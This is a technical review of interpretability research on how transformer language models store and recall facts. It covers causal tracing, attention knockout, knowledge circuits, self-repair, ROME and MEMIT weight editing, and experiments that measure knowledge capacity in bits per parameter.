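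This doesn't show that the feed-forward layers hold the fact, because a clean output from any sublayer at "Needle" carries information about which building the prompt names, and that alone could help later layers find the answer. Meng and colleagues therefore ran a second test, called severing, in which they again restored the residual stream at the last subject token but forced the feed-forward layers at that position to keep their outputs from the corrupted run. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, although they still contained information identifying the Space Needle, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

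So recall requires something that feed-forward layers in the lower and middle part of the network do at the subject's last token. They might add "Seattle", or they might add only that the Space Needle is a tower in an American city and leave the city's name to a later layer. Meng and colleagues favoured the first reading. They proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject, that these facts accumulate in the stream, and that attention in high layers copies the result to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact, and tested the proposal by editing the weights of one middle layer.

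*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each activation, and found the same two sites in every language model it tested. At the early site, however, it found that attention was active as well as the feed-forward layers. In LLaVA models, which add image input to a language model, only the later site was active, even when the underlying language model normally uses the early one. Use of the early site therefore seems to depend on whether the subject reaches the model as text or as an image.

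### Enrichment, relation and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked parts of the computation while leaving the input intact. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

Their main tool, attention knockout, extends the causal mask to also hide chosen earlier positions from the last one, so no head can move information directly from those positions to the last. Information blocked in one layer could still cross in another, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In a second test, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive attention or feed-forward sublayers at the last subject token.

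To measure what the subject's vector contains, they also projected it onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring words and, leaving out common words, calculated the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. They call this share the attributes rate.

One of their prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". In their account, the first step happens at "Music", the last subject token. The token embeddings contain little about the company. Across GPT-2 XL's subjects, the average of a name's token embeddings has an attributes rate of about 4%. The rate rises to nearly 50% as the vector above the last subject token passes up the network, and feed-forward layers cause most of this increase. For example, one of the neurons that add most to the vector for Beats Music is in layer 20, and its feed-forward value promotes "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud".

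In the second step, the relation reaches the last position, "by". A gradient-based analysis of this prompt suggests that the word "owned" matters directly only in the first few layers, after which the vector at "by" already holds the necessary information. In the third step, attention heads in the upper layers attend from "by" to "Music" and retrieve "Apple".

| Step | Place in the prompt | What the researchers blocked | Average effect in GPT-2 XL |
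|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | at "Music" | ten early feed-forward layers | attributes rate falls by about 88% |
| Enrichment | at "Music" | ten attention sublayers | attributes rate falls by less than 30% |
| Relation | from "is owned" to "by" | attention to non-subject words | answer's probability falls by 35–45% |
| Extraction | from "Beats Music" to "by" | attention to the subject, middle to upper layers | answer's probability falls by up to 60% |

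The figures are averages over all the prompts, and "Beats Music" only illustrates where each step would occur. The last figure is partly inflated because GPT models lose much of their accuracy when the last position can't attend to the first token, whatever that token is, and in this prompt the first token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues let the last position attend to the first token, blocking attention to the rest of the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 40%. They also found that the prediction usually survived if the last position could still attend to the last token of the subject's name. Otherwise, the probability typically fell by between 50% and 100%.

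To test whether the third step produces the answer, they projected each sublayer's output at the last position onto the vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, the top word of at least one attention output matched the model's final answer in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The attention rate fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other words, so attention needs both the subject and the relation to produce the right word. In GPT-J, the rates were 76.7% for attention and 41% for feed-forward outputs.

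The heads do more than copy the most prominent word from the subject's vector. When a match occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of that vector, and the attention output moved it to first place. A rank of 1,000 is still high in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so enrichment seems to give the answer a high rank but not the top one. This makes sense when a prompt names its subject first, because the causal mask hides the words that follow. The vector above "Music" can't reflect that the prompt is about ownership.

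The attributes rate is a rough measure because it would count "music" or "company" as an attribute of Beats Music, though neither word identifies its owner. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that vocabulary projection is least reliable in early layers, but they doubt that this explains a steady rise through the whole network. A vector that has missed ten feed-forward updates may be unlike any that the later layers received in training, so some of the 88% fall may reflect general damage.

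### Why the deepest layers score highest

The three steps explain why direct attribution gives so much credit to deep attention layers. Extraction happens late, at the last position and mostly through attention, and Yu and Ananiadou scored only what sublayers add at that position. Whatever the early feed-forward layers added to "Music" counts toward the head that extracted it. The two methods' results therefore agree on most of the process, and Yu and Ananiadou's query neurons, many of them in early feed-forward layers, seem to be the same first step, found by working backward from the prediction.

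These experiments do not show how much of the fact each sublayer stores. Geva and colleagues multiplied the heads' value-output matrices by the embedding and unembedding tables and searched the results for facts. For 30.2% of the matches in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's matrix placed the answer among the ten highest-scoring words for one of the subject's tokens. For example, one head in layer 37 links "iPod" to "Apple", and one in layer 36 links "Korea" to "Seoul". In GPT-2 XL, such links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

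This is evidence that attention weights store associations, even in a model whose feed-forward layers could have stored them all. The embedding table may again hold part of the link between "Korea" and "Seoul", though. The heads also depend on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave them the subject's vector from an early layer, attention produced the answer up to 50% less often. Early feed-forward layers add many things associated with the subject, and a head then picks one out, sometimes using an association in its own weights. This makes it hard to say that one sublayer stores "Apple" and the other only moves it.

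### When the tests disagree

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated these experiments on 17 models. They used 100 CounterFact sentences that the model could complete correctly, whereas the original causal tracing used 1,000 facts. Their four main models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and an appendix covers others with up to 14 billion.

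Three tests were applied at the last subject token. The restoring and severing tests follow Meng and colleagues. The third, a knockout test, sets the outputs of five consecutive attention or feed-forward sublayers to zero and measures how many of the top 50 words are still related to the subject. Near-synonyms count as well as exact matches.

| Model | Restoring: early sublayer with a high effect | Severing attention: share of the effect lost | Severing feed-forward: share of the effect lost | Knockout: early sublayer whose loss does great damage |
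|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | feed-forward | 31% | 70% | feed-forward |
| Llama 3.2 1B | feed-forward | 11% | 89% | feed-forward |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | attention | 8% | 84% | attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | attention | 0% | 84% | attention |

(The last model is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own reasoning model.)

In the two Qwen-based models, restoring and knockout point to early attention, but severing points to the feed-forward layers about as strongly as it does in Llama. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing fails to suppress attention properly, because information can take another route when one is blocked. They rely on the knockout results and say that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

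Another reading fits all three results without assuming that any of the tests is flawed. Early attention at the last subject token might mainly help identify the subject, for example by adding information from "Beats" to the vector at "Music". Restoring its clean output would then help a lot, because the noise has destroyed that information. Severing it would do little harm, because the restored vector already identifies the subject. Knocking it out of a normal run would leave the feed-forward layers with a vector for "Music" alone, from which they would retrieve few facts about the company. On this reading, attention in Qwen is necessary for recall because it moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layers may still hold the facts.

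Choe and colleagues ran the restoring test on 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens. It still pointed to early attention in the Qwen-based models, so joining up the parts of a name can't be the whole explanation. But a head can also attend to its own position, so its clean output at a one-token subject still carries clean information about that token, and restoring that output partly undoes the noise. The knockout test can't settle the question either, because it counts words related to the subject and doesn't check whether the model still gives the right answer.

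A similar division of labour appears in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026), restoring first-layer attention recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%.

The contrast between model families is also less clear in other models than in the four main ones. GPT-2 large showed a strong effect of early attention in the restoring test, unlike the other GPT models. Llama 3.2 3B showed no clear effect when attention was restored, but knocking out its early attention did serious damage. In the larger Qwen models, restoring showed effects for both attention and feed-forward layers, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues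 checked whether feed-forward width, number of heads, grouped-query attention or vocabulary size could explain the differences, but none of these separated the models in which attention mattered more from the rest. With 100 sentences per model, some of the exceptions may be noise.

### Several sets of layers for one fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked how many layers the subject's vector must pass through before the model can give the answer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each.

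Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first look for the layer at which the subject's vectors are ready. They copy the vectors above "Angela Merkel" from one layer into every higher layer, so that the name gets no further processing, and find the lowest layer for which the model still answers "German".

Hochman and colleagues then search for layers below that point which the model can skip. They use a second prompt, about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English". They feed the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into a chosen layer and give the layers it bypasses the activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. The search makes the longest jump it can each time. In the illustration, the embedding can jump to layer 4, but a jump to layer 5 makes the model answer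 "English". The next jump goes from layer 4 to layer 8. The layers where the jumps land form what they call a minimal path. They also repeat the search without requiring the path to end early, and often find a different set of layers.

| Average over the prompts | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
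| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Layer at which the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the second path, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For most facts, then, at least two different sets of layers are each enough to produce the right answer. In about a third of prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. This counts against the idea that a fact sits in one layer. Non-contiguous paths are more common in Qwen than in Llama, where two thirds of the main paths skip no layers.

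The experiment tests whole layers, so it doesn't show whether attention or the feed-forward layer was needed in any of them. A layer on the path also may not store any part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues say it might retrieve something, prepare the vector so that a later layer can retrieve it, or put the result into a usable form. If two sets of layers are each sufficient, the model could store two copies of "Merkel speaks German", or one copy spread over many layers and have several ways of preparing the vector. It is also unclear whether the model uses the second path in an ordinary run. When the researchers held the vector constant across skipped layers instead of feeding in activations for Bill Gates, the second path ended about three or four layers later, so its depth depends partly on the method.

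The results also complicate the three-step account, in which enrichment produces one finished vector for later heads to read. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the final vector of the main path to the layers above and used the other person's activations everywhere below, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later words in the prompt evidently also receive information about the subject from earlier stages of its processing. Word order may contribute to this. Most of these prompts name the relation first, so the vector above "Merkel" can already contain information from "mother tongue", and the model can start selecting an answer there. This is impossible in "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject comes first. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but they had few prompts of this second kind.

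### Self-repair

Redundant routes like these can hide a component's importance when researchers remove only that component. Some components also change their behaviour when another is missing, which researchers call self-repair. Hochman and colleagues describe two earlier findings. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered "backup heads", which take over a job only when the heads that normally do it are disrupted. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues named the general phenomenon the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Both findings mainly concern how information reaches the last position, whereas the redundant paths in Llama and Qwen are at the subject.

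Suppose one head adds 4 to the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" and a backup head adds 0.5. Removing the first head makes the backup add 3 instead, so the lead falls by only 1.5. That drop correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but it understates the head's direct contribution in the normal run by more than half. Removing both heads would lower the lead by the full 4.5.

Normalisation can produce some of this compensation without any backup. If the stream's contributions to the lead are 4 and 8, and the final normalisation divides by 4, the lead is 3. Removing the first contribution makes the stream vector shorter, so the divisor might fall to 3. The lead would then be 8/3, or about 2.7, instead of the 2 that a fixed divisor would give.

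Blocking many layers at once partly solves this problem. When Geva and colleagues cut attention to the relation words in just one layer of GPT-2 XL, the answer's probability hardly changed, but cutting it in nine neighbouring layers produced the 35–45% loss. A small loss after removing one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer does nothing. However, blocking more layers makes it harder to tell at what depth the effect occurs, and it pushes the residual stream further from its normal values, so a large loss after removing ten layers is weaker evidence of storage than it looks.

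### Knowledge circuits

Instead of testing sublayers separately, one can look for the smallest network of connections that still produces the answer. In 2024, Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, did this mainly for GPT-2 medium and large. They treated the embedding, every attention head, every feed-forward layer and the output as nodes in a graph. An edge between two nodes represents what the earlier one contributes to the later one's input. They set one edge at a time to zero and scored it by how far the log probability of the right answer fell:

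score(edge) = log P(answer) − log P(answer without the edge)

If the score was below a threshold, they permanently deleted the edge and moved on to the next. The remaining edges form a knowledge circuit.

The circuit that GPT-2 medium uses to complete "The official language of France is" contains both attention and feed-forward sublayers. A head in layer 14 attends to the relation and outputs words like "language". Another head in the same layer attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". The feed-forward layer in layer 17 takes input from both heads, and "French" is the top word in the residual stream after this layer. Heads in layers 18 and 20 then raise its probability further.

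Merullo and colleagues had described a different process in the same model, in which attention delivers the country's name and a feed-forward layer turns it into the capital. Yao and colleagues found that "France" had almost no probability at the last position in the relevant layers, so they think the head extracts information about the language, as in the third step of Geva and colleagues' account. Merullo and colleagues' prompt asked for a capital and included a worked example about another country, so the model may use either process, depending on the question.

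A wrong answer in the same study shows that a model can encode a fact and still fail to output it. Given "The official currency of Malaysia is called", GPT-2 medium built up support for both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" before layer 15. An attention head in that layer then selected "Malaysian", and the later layers could not correct the mistake. Attention caused the error, but the weights that associate Malaysia with the ringgit may be elsewhere.

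Yao and colleagues tested whether the circuits are complete by running them with the rest of the model switched off and counting how often the right answer was among the top ten words. In GPT-2 medium, circuits containing less than a tenth of the original graph scored 0.73 on average on the facts used to build them, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On new facts of the same kinds, they scored 0.47, slightly above the full model's 0.44, while random circuits of the same size scored 0.

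Scores for individual kinds of fact varied widely around these averages. For the languages of countries, the circuit scored 0.75 on new facts and the full model only 0.16. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the circuit scored 0.13 and the full model 0.93. Yao and colleagues suggest that a circuit can do better because it leaves out noise from other components. But a circuit that promoted ten widely spoken languages after any question about languages could also get many answers into the top ten, without recalling anything about the country. Chughtai and colleagues found that feed-forward layers in Pythia do promote whole categories in this way.

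Self-repair also affects which circuit a search finds. If a backup compensates for a missing edge, that edge gets a low score and the search deletes it. When the search then tests the backup, nothing is left to compensate for its removal, so the backup looks essential and stays. The circuit may therefore show one route that is sufficient under these conditions, and a search in a different order might have kept another.

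### Stopping one kind of sublayer

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, used a blunter intervention. They chose a layer in Pythia-410M, which has 24, and removed the output of every attention sublayer, or of every feed-forward layer, from there to the top. They then checked where the model's original first choice ended up in the ranking. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", some of the results were:

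| Stopped from layer | Rank of the original choice, attention stopped | Rank of the original choice, feed-forward stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the final word choice depends more directly on the feed-forward layers in this model. For this prompt, that is clearly true only when the stop begins in the first few layers. Between layers 10 and 16, stopping attention pushed the original choice further down than stopping the feed-forward layers did. However, the feed-forward layers had more influence on how the model spread probability over the vocabulary. Stopping them from layer 12 changed the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by 5.0, compared with 0.6 for attention.

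The only other prompt with reported results is about neural networks and symbolic methods, and neither prompt asks for a fact. This choice of prompts probably understates how important attention is for recall. Blocking attention from layer 0 onward leaves the model with only the last token, and "when" suggests plausible next words by itself, unlike the "is" in "The capital of France is".

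## Evidence from editing weights

Many researchers have looked for stored facts by changing a model's weights instead of its activations. They reason that if editing one layer's weights changes one fact, however it is worded, and little else, that layer stored the fact. But an edit could also succeed by adding a new fact that outweighs the old one, wherever the old one is stored.

### Knowledge neurons

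Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in single neurons of BERT, a Transformer that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank:

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of "Dublin" as a function of the neuron's activation, and P′ is the slope of P. If only this neuron varies, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "Dublin" falls when the neuron's activation is set to zero.

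A neuron can also score highly because it responds to the wording of one prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore compared about nine prompts for each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on a large share of them. This left an average of 4.1 of BERT's 36,864 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.2 of these neurons, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

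Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons picked only for being highly active made almost no difference. Some fall was expected, because the score used to pick a fact's neurons already measures the effect of switching them off. The size of the fall is more informative, because BERT kept about 71% of the right answer's probability without these neurons, so they can't be the only place where it holds the fact.

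To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' feed-forward values and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases, but never when they changed random neurons instead. The method works poorly on GPT models. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, the new answer outranked the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before editing.

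### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall facts at the subject's last token. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the output matrix W of one such layer as an associative memory that maps what they call a key, k, to a value, v = kW. The key is the vector of all the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream there. Unlike the feed-forward key of a single neuron, k depends on the prompt and covers every neuron in the layer.

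Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations to get k₁. With all weights fixed, it then uses gradient descent to find v₁, an output of the layer that would make the model predict "Paris" while keeping its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. Finally, ROME changes W so that it maps k₁ to v₁.

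The last step assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to many existing pairs, stacked as the rows of K and V. Such a fit satisfies KᵀKW = KᵀV. Requiring the edited matrix W′ to satisfy k₁W′ = v₁ exactly, while otherwise fitting the old pairs as well as possible, adds one term with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

KᵀKW′ = KᵀV + k₁ᵀλ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KᵀK gives C(W′ − W) = k₁ᵀλ. The constraint then fixes λ, and the result is

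W′ = W + C⁻¹k₁ᵀ (v₁ − k₁W) / (k₁C⁻¹k₁ᵀ)

The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The real K is unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors on Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the edit's effect on other subjects. A subject with activations k receives the same change, v₁ − k₁W, multiplied by (kC⁻¹k₁ᵀ)/(k₁C⁻¹k₁ᵀ). If C is the identity matrix and k₁ = (2, 1), a subject with activations (1, −2) is unaffected, while one with activations (2, 0) receives four fifths of the change. An edit is therefore specific only if the layer's activations already separate the subject from others.

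Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact. The table's first two columns show how often the new attribute was more probable than the true one. The last column shows how often the true attribute remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
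| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one feed-forward layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits around layer 18 of 48, within the range tracing had identified, carried over best to paraphrases. The edits also affected text that never mentioned the edited statement. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL described it as standing across from St. Peter's Basilica. Yao and colleagues found that the edited information mainly enters at the edited layer and that attention heads in later layers carry it to the last position, much as in the usual account of recall.

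Some edits changed more than they should have. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model sometimes described the game as if it were office software. The scores for similar subjects would not reflect this damage, because it affects the edited subject itself.

### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once under the name MEMIT. ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats as the main one between the two. With the new pairs stacked as K₁ and V₁, the update is

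W′ = W + (C + K₁ᵀK₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀ (V₁ − K₁W)

A larger C protects old associations at the expense of new ones.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It calculates how the residual stream at the subject needs to change by the end of layer 8, then edits layer 3 to produce a sixth of that change. It reruns the model, edits layer 4 to produce a fifth of the remaining change, and continues until layer 8 produces the rest.

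After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new attribute outranked the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% for paraphrased prompts. The same number of sequential ROME edits left both figures near 50%, no better than chance. MEMIT worked better when it edited more layers, and considerably worse when it edited late feed-forward layers, where causal tracing effects are small. Early and middle feed-forward layers can evidently store thousands of new facts, and later layers can use the information they add.

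However, such edits also affect facts they weren't meant to change. MEMIT's 10,000 edits lowered the score for similar subjects from 83.5% to 73.7%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time and found that this score declined continuously. Later edits also erased earlier ones, though only a little over a third as often as with ROME. This is what one would expect if each edit slightly changed what the model had stored about other subjects and these changes added up.

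### Editing attention instead

Meng and colleagues also edited attention in GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning W_Q, W_K and W_V for every head in layer 33 to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In causal tracing, attention's effect peaks near this layer. The edited model completed the training prompt with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described the tower as a symbol of France. Meng and colleagues conclude that late attention helps select the next word, while the fact is stored in the feed-forward layers.

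The two edits in this comparison differ in method as well as location. The feed-forward edit used ROME, while the attention edit used fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes, a method that also generalised poorly when applied to a feed-forward layer. The attention edit left W_O unchanged and covered only one layer, although Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and attributes in about 150 heads of the same model.

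The MEMIT experiments are harder to dismiss, because Meng and colleagues tried editing both early and late attention layers in GPT-J and found that both worked considerably worse than editing feed-forward layers. But feed-forward layers may simply be easier to edit. The feed-forward output matrix in GPT-J takes 16,384 inputs and the attention output matrix takes 4,096, so the feed-forward layer has more room to keep the activations for different subjects apart. A stronger test would edit early attention in the Qwen models, where Choe and colleagues found that blocking early attention greatly damages recall.

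### Tracing does not predict where an edit works

On average, ROME edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether this also holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is largest.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) used ROME to edit 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, editing each fact separately at nine layers. Each edit was scored by how much it raised the new attribute's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 20% to 90% scores 70/80, or 0.875. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, while the causal tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. At layer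 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits did slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects.

ROME's high success rate probably accounts for part of this. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, with paraphrases, and in GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing a fact's location should help more. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

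Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. This fits the earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could hold any fact. On this account, tracing still has some value, since it correctly pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. It seems to reveal a route that facts generally take, but not which layer holds a particular fact. Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at a software library's default layer.

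Hochman and colleagues (2026) proposed another explanation: because the model must process a subject's vector in several steps before it can answer, an edit works at any step the computation must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not test this by editing. It would explain why edits succeed in early layers, but the main paths they found in Llama end on average before layer 5, and ROME still works at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J. If the two models are alike in this respect, an edit that late can't be changing a necessary early step, and more likely overrides the result before the remaining heads use it.

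### Whether edits change knowledge

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. Using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", they found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Both were in the upper layers, where the same search finds neurons for facts.

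Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching it off reversed BERT's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2% of sentences. These results are evidence against neurons that specialize in facts, but feed-forward weights could still hold both facts and patterns of word use.

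Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME edits have the consequences that a changed belief would. After an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

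The first failure follows from how ROME works. "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain "Canada", so the model never produces the activations that trigger the edit. Meng and colleagues had already noted that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. What people regard as one fact may therefore be several associations in the model, and an edit changes only one of them. The toothache case is more damaging, because the edit's effect depended on which of two phrases with the same meaning the prompt used.

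Niu and colleagues also cite a 2023 evaluation of whether edits carry over to related facts. For example, if an edit changes the university a person attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the city where they studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded about 90% of the time on simple rephrasings but only about 50% on related facts. If knowledge requires this kind of consistency, ROME inserts little of it. But a pattern that makes "Paris" likely after "The capital of France is" is enough to supply the next word, even if it fails when the question is reversed.

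### The old fact after an edit

ROME's update doesn't depend on where the model stored the old fact. The search for v₁ uses only the effect of the layer's output on the prediction, and the formula then replaces k₁W with v₁ whatever k₁W contained. Suppose other layers raise the logit of "Seattle" by 6 and the layer to be edited affects neither city's logit. If the edit makes that layer raise the logit of "Paris" by 10, the model will answer "Paris", although every weight that supported "Seattle" is unchanged. The update doesn't require a feed-forward layer either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, an architecture without attention, on the grounds that any linear map can serve as an associative memory.

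Removing weights is a more direct test of storage, because it can't introduce a competing answer. Dai and colleagues set the feed-forward values of 20 neurons to zero for each of four relations and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right answers more probability. For places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while for other relations it rose by only 1.1%. But a perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT gave the right birthplaces very little probability even before the removal. It did much better on citizenship, where perplexity rose only from 28 to 38. The 20 neurons seem to have held part of what BERT used for citizenship, but that part may have been a general tendency to predict a country rather than the right country for each person.

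A ROME edit changes only the matrix W, so the new fact is stored there. The edit also works on paraphrases, which shows that later layers can use a fact that a feed-forward layer adds at the subject. The model may well have recalled the old fact in the same way, but the edit would have worked just as well if several layers had supplied the old fact together, or if attention weights had held part of it.

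## Evidence from training models under controlled conditions

Editing experiments use a finished model, and nobody can list all the facts in its training text or say how often each one occurred. Researchers who train a model from scratch can write the facts themselves, choose how often the model sees them, and remove or freeze part of the network before training starts. Like the work of Elhage and colleagues on small attention-only models, these experiments show what a sublayer can store when other parts of the network are removed or frozen, which may differ from what it stores in a full GPT.

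### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, as well as a work city. A program turned these attributes into six sentences, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ". It chose from 50 templates for each attribute and shuffled the order of the sentences. Most of the models were versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters.

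Because the attributes are random, one can calculate exactly how much information a biography contains. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. That makes about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. (The city of work adds nothing, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.) The model must also learn which names occur. With 100,000 people and 160 million possible names, this adds log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000), or 10.6 bits per person. Storing all of this information perfectly for 100,000 people would take about 5.8 million bits.

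Real models make errors, so the formula takes their loss into account:

bits per parameter = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of attribute combinations and P the number of parameters. The average loss on a full name is p₁, and the average loss on all of a person's attributes together is p₂. For a perfect model, e^p₁ equals N and e^p₂ equals 1. If a model gives the right combination of attributes a probability of only 1/1,000, e^p₂ is 1,000 and the attributes count for about 37.6 bits instead of 47.6. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, a model needs at least this many bits in its weights to reach such losses on random data.

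When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, in varying words, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 100,000 biographies fill a model of about 3 million parameters. When the text stated each fact only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, the models could answer questions about most of the facts they had stored about the other half, so the knowledge was not tied to particular sentences.

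The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on the data and the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models.

### Smaller feed-forward layers, or none

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained versions of GPT-2 with feed-forward layers a quarter of the usual size, and versions with none at all.

| Feed-forward layers | Weights per layer | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures |
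|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12d² | about 2 | about 1 |
| A quarter of the usual size | 6d² | about the same | about the same |
| None | 4d² | about the same | lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |

Attention can therefore store facts. The biographies use only 3,275 different tokens, so the embedding table is too small to explain the result except in very small models. In a model with the depth and width of the smallest GPT-2 but no feed-forward layers, the table would contain about 8% of the weights.

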